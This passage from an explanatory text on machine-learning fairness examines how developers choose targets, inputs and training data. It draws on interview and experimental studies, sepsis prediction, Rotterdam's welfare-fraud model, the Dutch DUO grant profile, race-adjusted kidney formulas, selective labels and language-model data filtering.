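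Developers judged a possible target by five criteria: construct validity, predictive performance, simplicity, portability (whether the same target would work at another school or clinic) and the resources it required. These criteria often conflicted. The head of a team that built an essay-scoring tool considered a model with several targets, which would have been more valid, but dropped it because it made the software unreliable. A developer of maths-tutoring software could have measured learning better by testing pupils more often, but decided against it because the tests would have taken time away from lessons.

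The interviewees were more flexible about validity than about performance. Several had fixed cut-offs for performance, and one used an AUROC of 0.7 to decide whether to continue a project. (AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Caruana's pneumonia network scored 0.86.) Nobody had a comparable number for validity, which depends on several kinds of evidence and takes judgement to assess. They tolerated more flaws when they thought less was at stake. The maths-tutoring developer accepted an imperfect measure for tracking changes to the software, but said that university admissions might need a stricter standard.

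This flexibility may be reasonable in any one decision, but it does harm when it always works in the same direction. In several projects, Guerdan and colleagues saw signs of what they call standard erosion, in which a team repeatedly relaxes its standard of validity to gain performance or simplicity. A team that will lower its minimum standard for validity but not for performance will tend to give up validity whenever the two conflict.

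The researchers also gave each interviewee a hypothetical task. For most of those in healthcare, it was to imagine a model that would help an emergency department find patients with high "medical acuity". They could choose among five recorded outcomes, including admission to hospital, death in hospital and a stay of at least 12 hours. They discussed which would make better targets, then reconsidered after seeing how well models predicted each one. One participant objected to length of stay because a patient might wait 12 hours in a crowded or understaffed department without being very sick. Medical spending has the same fault as a measure of need. The participant's objection shows that developers can recognise an invalid target without formal training in measurement, at least when someone asks them to think about it.

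### Replacing and combining targets

When a target failed one of the criteria, the interviewees often tried to fix the problem before giving up. The simplest fix was to choose another target. One researcher wanted to predict health complications from diabetes and started with heart disease, but it was hard to predict. The available blood measurements were more relevant to the kidneys, so the researcher switched to kidney function. Performance improved, but the inputs were now closely related to the definition of the target, so it was unclear whether the model was forecasting anything or partly recovering the answer from its inputs. The researcher accepted this because the aim was to demonstrate a new method, but would have worried more about a model meant for patients.

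Others combined several outcomes into one target. A data scientist who wanted to predict the "academic work ethic" of first-year university students felt that school grades alone mixed effort with knowledge. The solution was to predict each student's grades from standardised test scores and take the difference:

work ethic = actual grades − grades predicted from test scores.

If students with a certain test score average 3.4 on the American four-point grade scale, a student with that score and an average of 2.9 gets a work-ethic score of −0.5, which is treated as a sign of poor work ethic. But the same −0.5 could belong to a student who works evenings to support a family, or whose school marks harshly. The data scientist had some evidence for the measure. While teaching a first-year class, he or she noticed that students with low work-ethic scores were more willing to copy homework, and the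 scores were also consistent with later records of who stayed and graduated. But the first check was informal, and the second can't distinguish poor work ethic from circumstances such as a job, since a student whose job leaves little time to study may also be more likely to drop out.

Combined targets can be hard to defend to colleagues. One interviewee built a model of pupils' "engagement" from several outcomes, but software engineers and product managers distrusted it when it contradicted their belief that a new feature had worked. The interviewee found it easier to justify a single outcome regarded as "hard data", and dropped the combined measure despite thinking it more valid. In this case colleagues' prior beliefs affected the target, though the beliefs were about a product rather than a group of people.

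Guerdan and colleagues describe three other strategies. Developers may borrow a target or a standard from earlier work. The essay-scoring team did this with the field's usual measure of accuracy, and its model almost never gave the top mark, while some pupils rewrote their essays as many as 60 times trying to get it. Developers may also predict something easy to obtain and check it against a better measure that exists for only a few cases, as the maths-tutoring developer did by using performance in an early lesson as a stand-in for reading ability. The third strategy is to keep the target and refine its definition. One data scientist worked with vets through 20 to 30 versions of a definition of animal diseases, and accepted that about 10% of cases would still be wrong.

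Most of these repairs began with a visible problem, such as a low score. Only one interviewee described abandoning a project over a flaw that didn't show in the model's scores. The project was to flag patients at risk of coeliac disease, and the first model accurately predicted the results of patients' coeliac tests. The data scientist, who happened to have read some biostatistics, then realised that doctors had tested only patients who already looked ill, although the clinic would use the model on everyone. The project ended because of this, even though it had strong support and was close to completion.

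Guerdan and colleagues argue against fixing the target in advance, because people need to work with the data to discover what it can support. Strict planning, they say, would have ruled out some of the best ideas, such as the early-lesson measure of reading. This is a fair point about creativity, but the same freedom also allowed the swap from heart to kidneys. The interviews can't show which outcome is more common, because the researchers recruited participants through their own professional networks and relied on what those participants remembered and chose to tell. Many of the examples also come from highly experienced practitioners, and less experienced ones may well do worse.

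### The pull towards easily predicted targets

Interviews also can't show whether seeing a performance score changes what people choose. Guo and colleagues tested this in an experiment with 48 science and technology students. All had completed at least a course or tutorial in machine learning, and 33 had applied it to a real problem. They imagined working for a university during the Covid-19 pandemic. In one task, they chose a target for a model that would find students with mental health problems, so that the university could offer them therapy. In the other, the model would find students whose academic performance had dropped and who might need tutoring.

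For each task, participants had ten yes/no answers from a student survey. They could use one answer as the target or join two with "or", which gave 55 candidates (10 single answers and 45 pairs). For mental health, the answers ranged from often worrying about one's mental health to often washing one's hands. The system trained a model for any candidate and reported its sensitivity, the share of actual positives that a model finds (75% for the furniture chain's retention model). The researchers told participants to consider both sensitivity and relevance to the goal, but didn't say how to weigh them.

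Each participant did both tasks, with a different interface for each, so 24 people used each of four interfaces:

- **Baseline** offered no recommendations. Participants built candidates themselves and saw how well the models performed.
- **Performance First** ranked all the candidates by sensitivity.
- **Relevance First** ranked them by an estimate of relevance and displayed that estimate.
- **Pareto Front** displayed both measures and put at the top the candidates that no other candidate beat on both.

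To estimate how relevant each candidate was to the goal, the system used a language model to turn their descriptions into vectors, or lists of numbers. It then calculated how closely the two vectors pointed in the same direction.

People who used Baseline or Performance First chose targets that were easier to predict but less relevant. The table gives the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. A dash marks a comparison with no reported effect size.

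| Comparison | Loss of relevance (language model's scores) | Loss of relevance (participants' own judgements) | Gain in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline against Relevance First | 1.14 | – | – |
| Baseline against Pareto Front | 1.16 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Performance First against Relevance First | 1.33 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Performance First against Pareto Front | 1.34 | 0.84 | 1.13 |

These are large effects. If the scores follow a bell curve, a g of 1.16 means the average choice made with Pareto Front was more relevant than about 88% of choices made with Baseline.

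The researchers also tracked which candidates people examined. Baseline users began with highly relevant targets and drifted towards ones with higher sensitivity. Relevance First users drifted the same way but stopped sooner, apparently because they saw the relevance score fall. Performance First users moved towards greater relevance but stayed close to the high-sensitivity candidates they started with, which looks like anchoring. Pareto Front users explored least, examining 8.5 different candidates on average, compared with 14.8 for Baseline users. They also took less time (286 seconds compared with 402), although that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.098).

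Participants' own ratings didn't reflect the difference. Whichever interface they used, they rated their final choice "moderately relevant" on average and were about equally satisfied and confident. But in interviews, 18 said the rankings or scores had biased their selections. One Performance First user had picked two candidates, noticed that others had higher sensitivity, and then decided on reflection that "there's a reason that this could be relevant". A developer who reasons this way can sincerely defend a target he first noticed only because of its score.

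### How far the experiment can be trusted

The measure of relevance is a weak point because the same language model scored people's final choices and produced the relevance scores shown in two of the interfaces. Anyone who followed the display would therefore have scored well. To check this, the researchers used participants' judgements, made before each task, about which of two candidates was more relevant. They turned these into a score for each candidate with a Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people judge candidate i more relevant than candidate j is pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ), where p is a candidate's strength. As the table shows, the effects shrank by more than a third but kept their direction. The difference between Baseline and Pareto Front was no longer statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.066).

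That comparison matters most for ordinary practice, because a developer without a special tool is in roughly the same position as a Baseline user. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that ranking targets by performance leads people to choose less relevant ones, but weaker evidence that they do so without a ranking. The researchers also suggest that quick feedback encourages people to pursue performance, but the experiment can't show this because all four interfaces trained models quickly.

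The researchers also built the conflict between relevance and sensitivity into the tasks. For mental health, they selected ten survey answers for which the conflict existed. They couldn't find a similar set for academic performance, so they reused the mental health data under new names, giving the most relevant name to the answer that was hardest to predict. The results therefore show what people do when relevance and performance conflict, but not how often such conflicts occur. The instructions didn't say how to balance the two, so no particular choice was wrong. But the experiment does establish that the balance people struck depended on which number the screen displayed, and that is a poor reason to prefer one target to another.

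Finally, the participants were students. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have a clearer idea of what makes a model useful and pay less attention to a score. The interviews give some reason to doubt that experts are immune, since experienced data scientists also held firm on performance and gave way on validity. Handing the choice to a language model is no escape either, because such models often fail to model the right target without guidance, as Zhang and Coston (2026) found in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*

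### When predictability deserves weight

Developers can still have good reason to give up some relevance. Suppose 100 patients are going to develop sepsis. Warning doctors 12 hours ahead would prevent serious harm to 3 of every 10 patients identified, and warning them 3 hours ahead would prevent it for 2 of every 10. If the 12-hour model identifies 30 of the 100 patients and the 3-hour model identifies 60, with the same number of false alarms, the 12-hour warnings prevent harm to 9 people and the 3-hour warnings to 12. The 12-hour model would have to identify more than 40 patients to be the better choice.

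The system in *Early detection of sepsis utilizing deep learning* (Lauritsen, Kalør and Kongsgaard, 2019) lost accuracy as it looked further ahead, with an AUROC of 0.856 three hours before sepsis began and 0.756 at 24 hours. A 2026 review, *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*, didn't find the same pattern across many systems. The average AUROC was 0.894 in 8 studies that predicted sepsis up to 4 hours ahead, and 0.926 in 22 studies that looked further ahead. This doesn't show that earlier prediction is easier, because the margins of error overlap, the studies defined the time window differently, and the reviewers chose the 4-hour dividing line after the fact. But a team shouldn't assume it must give up an early warning to get a reliable one. It should train one model to predict sepsis early and another to predict it closer to onset, then compare them.

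Even then, developers can get a higher score by asking an easier but useless question. Lauritsen, Thiesson and colleagues (2021), in *The Framing of machine learning risk prediction models*, showed this with 19,976 hospital admissions in Denmark. They framed the prediction of sepsis in four ways, always looking 12 hours ahead. In one version, the model assessed each sepsis patient exactly 12 hours before the illness began, and every other patient at a random moment. Its AUROC was 0.906, while the best models for the other three versions scored between 0.747 and 0.779. But no doctor could use it as tested, because nobody on a ward knows when a patient is exactly 12 hours from developing sepsis. The model also wrongly treated high blood oxygen as a sign of sepsis.

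A developer choosing by highest score would have picked this version. The researchers recommend starting with how doctors will use the model, including when they will consult it and what they will need to know then. Another version made a prediction whenever staff did a routine check for signs of deterioration. Its best score was only 0.779, but its predictions were relevant to a question that ward staff might ask.

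## Choosing the input variables

After choosing a target, a team decides which facts about each person the model will use to predict it. Badly chosen inputs can bias a model even if the target is sound. An input may record somebody's prejudiced judgement, or it may reveal a characteristic that the developers left out. Developers may also omit an input that matters more for one group than for another.

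### Three routes to bias

Suppose the furniture chain's interviewers rate each applicant's "professional manner" from 1 to 5, and they mark one group 0.5 points higher than another for the same conduct. If the model gives the rating a weight of 0.2, the favoured group's scores rise by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. If the chain hires everyone who scores above 0.6, a favoured applicant who should score 0.55 scores 0.65 and gets the job, while an equally good applicant from the other group doesn't. The developers may know nothing about the interviewers' prejudice, because they see only the ratings.

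An input can reveal a personal characteristic that developers left out if the two are correlated. Developers also call such an input a proxy, although it stands in for that characteristic rather than for a construct. In a segregated city, for example, a model that uses postcodes can treat ethnic groups differently even if it has no data on ethnicity. Several inputs together can have the same effect even if none of them would alone.

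A missing input can do harm even when the predictions are right on average. Suppose half the applicants in every group have a 90% chance of staying at the chain for a year, and the other half have a 50% chance. The length of an applicant's previous jobs separates the two halves, but the chain's data cover only jobs held in the country. The model can therefore predict the correct chance for each local applicant, but it has to predict the average, 70%, for every recent immigrant. If the chain hires people with a predicted chance of at least 80%, it hires half the locals and none of the immigrants, although half the immigrants are just as likely to stay as the locals it hires. A calibration check would not reveal the problem, because 70% of the immigrants would have stayed. With a cut-off of 60%, the chain would hire all the immigrants, so the missing input does the most harm when the cut-off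 is high.

### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a machine learning model to help decide which of its about 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The consulting firm Accenture helped build it. The model gave each person a score between 0 and 1, and each year the city investigated roughly the 1,000 people with the highest scores. Some only had to produce documents such as bank statements, while others had home visits in which investigators reportedly sorted through laundry and counted toothbrushes. Small errors led the city to cut people's benefits, demand repayment or stop the benefits altogether.

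The details are public because Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, spent two years obtaining the code and the model. The city refused to release the training data but sent charts of it, and the journalists found real records, without names, in the charts' source code.

The model had 315 inputs. According to WIRED's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), based on a joint investigation with Lighthouse, 54 of them recorded caseworkers' subjective assessments. These included comments on people's appearance and judgements of how well they could convince and influence others. The city also reduced free-text comments to a 1 if the caseworker had written anything and a 0 if the field was blank. "Shows no desire to achieve results" therefore had the same effect on the score as "shows desire to achieve results". The caseworkers' manual didn't mention that the model would use their notes.

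This conversion removed the content of any prejudiced comment, but it didn't make the input neutral. Lighthouse found that caseworkers were less likely to comment on matters such as attitude when a person spoke little Dutch. For one profile the journalists tested, a migrant worker, the blank fields slightly raised the score. An input labelled "attitude" can therefore partly measure how well two people can talk to each other. This isn't evidence of prejudice, because the caseworkers may have found it harder to judge people with whom they shared no language.

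About 20 of the inputs concerned language, though none gave ethnicity or place of birth. The language inputs included a person's spoken and written Dutch and whether the person had met the Dutch-language requirement for welfare. Another input gave each person's language as a number, and about half the people in the data had a 0, which the city could not explain. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which advises the government, has found that selecting people as high-risk based on language is indirect discrimination by origin.

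Language may also have predicted the fraud label because of honest mistakes. The city labelled a case as fraud whether the person had broken the rules deliberately or by mistake, and it acknowledged that many violations happen because recipients must report small changes through a process that many of them don't understand. People with poor Dutch could easily make more of these mistakes. A model that linked their language to "fraud" would then predict the label correctly without detecting dishonesty.

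The city trained the model on 12,707 people it had already investigated. It had picked some at random, some after anonymous tips, and some through checks on a whole category, such as all the men in one postcode. About half of the 12,707 had broken a rule, compared with about 21% of people the city had investigated at random. The data contained only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880. Age was nevertheless by far the most important input, and young people got higher scores.

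The model was also weak. The city's own evaluation found it 50% more accurate than picking people at random. If this means that it found 50% more violations, then about 32% of the people it selected would have broken a rule, and the other 68% would have been investigated for nothing. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the evaluation for the journalists, called the model "essentially random guessing". That is a little harsh if the 50% figure is right, but such a small gain is a poor justification for using 315 pieces of personal information.

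Rotterdam's developers had foreseen the risk of bias. Their code included a script to test whether the highest-scoring tenth contained too many people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status. The handbook for the city's data scientists didn't mention the script, and the city confirmed that it had never used the script. However, the city told WIRED that it had run similar tests, which found some groups overrepresented. It removed some proxies and continued to use the model until late 2021. That year, a city councillor said there was no bias in the model's inputs or outputs.

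The city eventually acknowledged that the language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background. *Re-examining benefit recipients*, the model's public entry in the Algorithm Register, says the city looked into building a better model but stopped because it could not rule out bias related to origin. The entry also says the model did not process age, but the city's own evaluation contradicts this.

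### Changing one characteristic at a time

The journalists first compared the scores of real groups, such as men and women. They counted anyone in the highest-scoring tenth of the training data as flagged. This was a test of demographic parity, which for women and men requires

P(flag | woman) = P(flag | man).

A gap between men and women wouldn't show that gender itself had affected the scores, because the women might also be younger, for example. The journalists therefore made two copies of the data, set everyone's gender to male in one and to female in the other, and left everything else as it was. They ran both copies through the model and compared each person's two scores. This tests whether the chance of a flag is equal when all other characteristics, C, are the same:

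P(flag | woman, C) = P(flag | man, C).

The model flagged 11.3% of people in the all-female copy and 9.0% in the all-male copy, so being recorded as a woman made a person about 1.25 times as likely to be flagged. The average scores of real women and men had differed by only 0.01, but the gap was almost 0.02 when only gender changed. Some other difference between the women and men, perhaps the women's better Dutch, had offset part of the effect.

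The two tests differed in the opposite direction for parents. The model flagged almost 17% of real parents, but only 10.9% of people in a copy of the data where everyone was changed to a parent of one child. Most of the parents' extra risk therefore came from other characteristics common among parents, such as having been in a relationship.

The journalists also changed groups of related inputs together. When they set all the relevant inputs to poor Dutch for everyone, the model flagged 2.22 times as many people as when they set them to good Dutch. The model was more than five times as likely to flag a profile combining motherhood, money problems and a migrant's circumstances as a profile with the opposite characteristics.

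This method produced some implausible people, such as a person over 60 with a small child, and a model's score for someone like that may mean little. The journalists reduced the problem by finding more than 130 rules that linked one input to another, and repeated the tests on synthetic data with mostly similar results. A more fundamental limit is that the method can only test characteristics that the model uses as inputs. Ethnicity wasn't an input, so trying to change it would have left every score the same and made the model look fair. The journalists had to change language instead, which is only an approximate substitute.

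The journalists also could not test whether the higher scores were justified. The city withheld the outcomes of the investigations, so they couldn't compare how often women and men with the same score had broken the rules, or which group had more false positives. A higher rate of flags for young people could reflect more violations, a focus on them in past investigations, or the tiny sample. Outcomes for the training data alone would not have settled this, because the city had selected many of those people for a reason rather than at random (the problem of selective labels). The journalists would have needed outcomes for randomly chosen people. The city had investigated some people at random, but didn't say which ones.

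### Profiles written by hand

The weights in Rotterdam's model came from data, but many Dutch authorities have used risk profiles in which staff chose the inputs and sometimes the weights too. An assumption about a group can then directly become a rule.

The crudest system was the *fraudescorekaart*, or fraud scorecard, a spreadsheet with a short program that scored welfare recipients. According to *Fraudescorekaart meldpunt*, by the trade union federation FNV, 158 municipalities used it from 2004 onwards. A person's score depended on such things as their level of education and whether they worked as a taxi driver or lived in a "risk neighbourhood". Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* states that no scientific evidence supported the indicators or their weights, and that no outsider had ever validated the calculation. A high score could lead to unannounced home visits.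 Officials phased out the scorecard in 2020, but five municipalities near Utrecht kept using the same calculation in another program.

The student-grant agency, DUO, had a more careful system. Dutch students get a larger grant if they live away from their parents, and DUO wanted to find those who only claimed to. From 2012 to 2023 it scored every recipient by type of education, age and distance from the parents' address. *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* ("Preventing prejudice", 2024), which DUO commissioned from the Dutch non-profit Algorithm Audit, traces these criteria to a pilot project and workshops around 2010. Staff had relied on experience, what they called common sense, and reading through lists of students for patterns. DUO then set the weights using data on 934 students, but left no record of how it had picked those students.

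The formula was

risk score = R₁ × (R₂ + R₃).

R₁ depended on education and ranged from 1.2 for the lowest levels of vocational training to 0.8 for university. R₂ depended on age and distance, and R₃ on discrepancies in the recorded age and on how long the student had lived away from home. If R₂ + R₃ was 50, a student at the lowest vocational levels scored 60 and a university student in the same circumstances scored 40.

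Algorithm Audit tested the staff's assumptions using random samples of students that DUO had checked in 2014 and 2017. Some distance categories, including living within a kilometre of one's parents, were reliably related to misuse of the grant, but age was not. Type of education was related to misuse in 2014 but not in 2017, which the auditors considered too inconsistent to justify a profile. The samples contained only 387 and 293 students, and fewer than 4% had misused the grant, so the audit could have missed a modest relationship. Still, DUO had been giving vocational students higher scores for a decade without good evidence. The government later conceded in a written answer to the Tweede Kamer (2024), the lower house of parliament, that type of education had not been a justified criterion.

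DUO's checks found misuse in 38.9% of cases in 2014 and 35.3% in 2019, about ten times the rate in the random samples. These figures are for the whole process, in which staff went through the scored lists and chose whom to visit, so they don't show that education or age helped to find misuse.

The effect on students with a non-European migration background became clear only when the national statistics office supplied figures on students' origins. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) used these figures and found that the profile had labelled these students high-risk 2.0 times as often as students of Dutch origin. They were also 3.0 times as likely to have a home visit that found no misuse. More visits also uncovered more misuse in this group, but the random samples were too small to show whether misuse was actually more common there.

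The staff's choices made the disparity worse. Among students the profile had labelled high-risk, staff selected those with a non-European background for checks 5.5 times as often as those of Dutch origin. Staff could see each student's name, and their instructions were to look for students registered near their parents, a factor already included in the score. Algorithm Audit found no sign of deliberate discrimination, but did not investigate how the disparity in manual selection had arisen. But according to a report quoted in Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*, it was known as early as 2010 that DUO employees mainly selected vocational students with "a non-Dutch-sounding last name", and nobody followed this up.

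A short list of criteria is much easier to inspect than the 500 decision trees in Rotterdam's model, but someone still has to inspect it. DUO's criteria had been public since 2012, and Algorithm Audit found no evidence that parliament, government auditors, lawyers or journalists had warned the agency about them in the early years. The government apologised in 2024 and announced €61 million in compensation. In May 2026, a state commission on discrimination called for an end to the government's current data-driven profiling (University of Amsterdam, *Risk profiling by the government*, 2026).

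### Deleting a sensitive variable

Leaving out sensitive characteristics is a common precaution, which Amsterdam also took with a welfare model, but it gave DUO false reassurance. After the scandal in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, DUO checked whether its profile discriminated directly and concluded that it didn't, since migration background wasn't one of the criteria. Algorithm Audit found no sign that DUO had considered whether the criteria might be proxies for migration background. Low-level vocational education and living close to one's parents were both strongly correlated with a non-European background.

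Developers can also delete the proxies, but they may lose useful information. Education was an easy case because the evidence for it was poor. Distance was harder because it helped predict misuse but also disadvantaged one group. No statistical test can show whether the gain justifies the harm. European law requires such a criterion to be an appropriate and necessary way to reach a legitimate aim.

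Deletion also makes bias harder to find if the organisation keeps no record of the characteristic anywhere. DUO had no data on students' backgrounds, so the first audit could not measure the disparity. In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) tried a partial substitute, software that sorts people into clusters by their other characteristics and looks for clusters that the profile flags unusually often. The most affected cluster contained more vocational students and more students living near their parents, which matched the known disparity. But the software only identifies suspicious clusters, and people then have to work out who is in them. Where the law allows it, a simpler solution is to hold the sensitive data separately for testing and keep it out of the model.

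Sometimes a model is fairer with the sensitive variable among its inputs. The furniture chain's interviewers provide an example. Let c be an applicant's true conduct, r the interviewer's rating, and G = 1 for the favoured group and 0 for everyone else. The rating is r = c + 0.5G, and the score an applicant deserves is

0.2c = 0.2r − 0.1G.

A model given both r and G can learn to subtract the undeserved 0.1, but a model without G can't distinguish an inflated rating from an earned one.

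This works only if the labels record what people actually did. If the same interviewers also supply the labels, the model cannot learn the correction. If the target is biased, including the group can make the predictions more biased. In the earlier example of medical spending, a model without group membership ranked people correctly by need, while a model that included it reproduced the spending gap exactly. Developers therefore need to find out whether the bias is in the inputs or in the target before they decide which variables to delete.

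The choice of inputs also depends on the purpose of the prediction. *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023) reports an expert committee's conclusions about which of Rotterdam's inputs a city could defend. The committee rejected professional appearance, assertiveness, postcode and low literacy. It accepted missed appointments and, more surprisingly, age. These judgements assumed that the city was looking for suspects. The committee would allow more inputs if the aim were to help people correct mistakes in their claims, because singling out a group for help affects it very differently from singling it out for suspicion.

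### Race in kidney-function formulas

The longest-running argument about including a sensitive variable comes from medicine. Doctors usually estimate how well a patient's kidneys filter blood with a formula based on the blood level of creatinine, a waste product that comes largely from muscle. Healthy kidneys remove creatinine, so a high level suggests poor function, but the level also depends on factors such as muscle mass and diet. Researchers fit these formulas to data from people whose kidney function they have measured directly, by tracking how fast the body clears an injected substance.

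In the American studies behind the older formulas, Black participants had higher creatinine on average than other participants with the same measured kidney function. A widely used formula from 2009 therefore multiplied the estimate for Black patients by 1.159. The case for this resembles that for correcting the interviewers' ratings. The target was a direct measurement, the input meant different things in different groups, and the adjustment made the estimates more accurate on average. Without it, Black patients could look sicker than they were, and doctors might give them too little of a drug or turn them down as kidney donors.

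Critics replied that race is a social category and a poor guide to any one person's body. The studies never established why creatinine differed, and the adjustment often performed badly for people in Africa, which suggests that it did not capture anything common to Black people. The adjustment could also delay treatment. In the United States, patients can start building up waiting time for a transplant when their estimated kidney function falls to 20. A Black patient with an unadjusted estimate of 18 would get an adjusted estimate of 18 × 1.159, or about 20.9, and could not start until the disease got worse.

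In 2021, a joint task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new formula, fitted without race. In the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the formula's developers, led by the kidney specialist Lesley Inker, compared its median errors with those of the 2009 version, in millilitres per minute per 1.73 m² of body surface.

| Formula | Black participants | Other participants |
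|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, with the race factor simply deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, fitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

Deleting the race factor from the old formula gave the largest error for Black participants. Refitting the formula without race roughly halved that error by shifting some of it to everyone else. The gap between the groups was 7.5, compared with 3.2 when the formula included race, so a developer who wanted the most equal errors would have kept race. The task force's choice makes more sense if underestimating a Black patient's kidney function is a less serious mistake than overestimating it. Many doctors thought so, given the long delays in treatment for Black patients.

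The race-free approach has largely prevailed. The US transplant network banned race-adjusted estimates in 2022, and from January 2023 it required hospitals to restore the waiting time that Black patients had lost. By early 2024, more than 14,000 of them had received a correction. International guidelines published in 2024 also advise against using race. European specialists have been less willing to adopt the 2021 formula, partly because it is less accurate for most of their patients.

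A better input removes much of the conflict. Cystatin C is a blood protein whose level depends less on muscle than creatinine's does. In Inker's study, a formula that used both substances and left out race was more accurate than the new creatinine formula and had a smaller gap between the groups. The task force recommended wider use of the cystatin C test, although it costs more than a creatinine test, and inflammation, obesity and some medicines can distort the result.

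## Selecting and labelling the training data

After choosing a target and inputs, a team still needs examples, each labelled with an answer. Sometimes answers exist only for people someone chose to examine. Language model developers, by contrast, have far too much material and discard most of it. Other teams start with no answers and pay people or use a language model to supply them.

### Labels that exist only for some people

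Suppose a benefits office has two groups of 1,000 recipients, and 10% of the people in each group have an error in their claim. The office investigates 100 people in the first group and 300 in the second, picking them at random within each group. It finds 10 errors in the first group and 30 in the second. If it records everyone else as clean, its data show error rates of 1% and 3%. A model trained on these data will learn that people in the second group are three times as likely to make an error, although the true rate is the same in both groups.

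Researchers call these selective labels because they exist only for cases that someone chose to examine. The mistake can also persist from year to year. If the office divides next year's 400 investigations in proportion to the recorded error rates, it will again investigate 100 people in the first group and 300 in the second, and record 1% and 3%. If it investigates only the group with the higher rate, it will record 4% in that group and 0% in the other.

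Leaving out the people nobody investigated is an obvious remedy, but it gives the correct rates here, 10 of 100 and 30 of 300, only because the office picked people at random. Rotterdam, for example, trained its model on people it had investigated, many of whom it had chosen for a reason rather than at random. Suppose the office's investigators instead pick out 100 suspicious claims in the first group and find 30 errors, then search more widely in the second and find 45 errors in 300 claims. Among the people they investigated, the rates are 30% and 15%, so the first group looks worse. If the office counts everyone else as clean, the rates are 3% and 4.5%, and the second group looks worse.

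Developers can't always correct for this by adding more inputs. As *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) points out, whoever chose the cases may have seen something that isn't in the data. An investigator might have picked a claim because the claimant sounded evasive on the phone. Two claimants can then look identical in the data even though one is much more likely to have made an error.

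The benefits office could go back and check more claims, but in some settings the missing answer doesn't exist. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, nobody can observe whether that person would have missed the court date or committed another crime if released.

Developers who predict conditions such as sepsis often label a patient negative if nobody ordered the relevant test, according to *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024). This is the same mistake the benefits office made. The researchers examined emergency visits at two teaching hospitals, one in Boston and one in Michigan, and matched Black and White patients by age, sex, main complaint and the urgency score that a nurse typically assigns on arrival.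 In Boston, 10.3% of the White patients had a blood culture, which can reveal a serious infection, compared with 9.5% of the Black patients. The difference in Michigan was similar.

These gaps are small, and one test showed the opposite pattern. In Boston, 19.3% of Black patients had a troponin test, which detects heart damage, compared with 17.2% of White patients. Models trained on these records might therefore underestimate the risk of infection in Black patients and the risk of heart damage in White patients. The researchers didn't train a model to check this, and they couldn't tell why doctors had ordered the tests. But their results suggest that developers shouldn't assume missing labels always disadvantage the same group.

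Selective labels also distort tests of the finished model. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) warns that a model's score on labelled cases can be a biased estimate of its performance on everyone, since the labelled cases aren't a random sample. Fairness checks have the same weakness. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) calls it naive to compare groups only among people a decision-maker has already accepted. A lender could find that accepted borrowers from two groups repay equally often, even though it rejects many reliable applicants from one of them.

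The best solution is to examine some people at random, as DUO did when it checked random samples of students. A random check of 100 people in each of the benefits office's groups would find about 10 errors in each. But judges can't release defendants at random, nor can doctors treat patients that way. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy* deals with patients whose treatment made it impossible to observe their chance of neurological recovery. It uses experts' estimates of what would have happened, and evaluates these uncertain cases separately from those with a known outcome. A model could also fill in the missing labels, but it would have to learn from the labelled cases, so it may carry over the bias in how they were selected.

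### How a filter recognises good text

Developers of large language models take much of their training text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They first apply simple rules, such as removing pages that aren't in English or that repeat themselves. They may then use a quality filter to choose among the remaining pages. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) applied one well-known set of filters to a sample of the archive. The simple rules left 13% of the text. Removing duplicates and applying a quality filter reduced this to 2.1%.

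"Quality" is as vague as "good employee", and developers usually define it by example. They name a set of texts they consider good, such as Wikipedia articles, and train a classifier to distinguish these reference texts from ordinary web pages. They then run the classifier on every page and drop the pages with low scores. If the classifier learns from equal numbers of reference texts and web pages, the ideal score for a page x is

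score(x) = r(x) / (r(x) + w(x)),

where r(x) is how common pages like x are among the reference texts, and w(x) is how common they are on the web.

Suppose a phrase appears in 1 of every 1,000 reference texts and 4 of every 1,000 web pages. If the classifier has only this phrase to judge by, it gives a page containing it a score of 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.2, and a filter with a cut-off of 0.5 drops the page. The page may be accurate and well written, but it scores badly because the people who wrote the reference texts seldom use that phrase.

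*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites the definition of quality filters as a way developers' values can enter a model. Researchers gave an early demonstration of this in 2022, when they ran the quality filter for GPT-3, one of OpenAI's early language models, on articles from American high school newspapers. The filter was more likely to rate an article as high quality if it came from a larger school in a wealthier, better-educated, urban area. Its ratings didn't match other sensible measures of quality, such as factual accuracy or literary acclaim.

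The effect extends beyond social groups. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) found that a widely used filter probably selects too much prose and too little computer code. A shortage of text in a dialect is easier to miss than a shortage of code, which a developer may notice quickly because standard tests include programming.

### African American Language in training data

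Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, searched 12 public collections of training text for African American Language, a variety of English that many African Americans use and that has its own grammatical rules. For example, "he be driving" describes a habit. The researchers used a classifier to find pages written in this variety and compared them with pages in what they call White Mainstream English.

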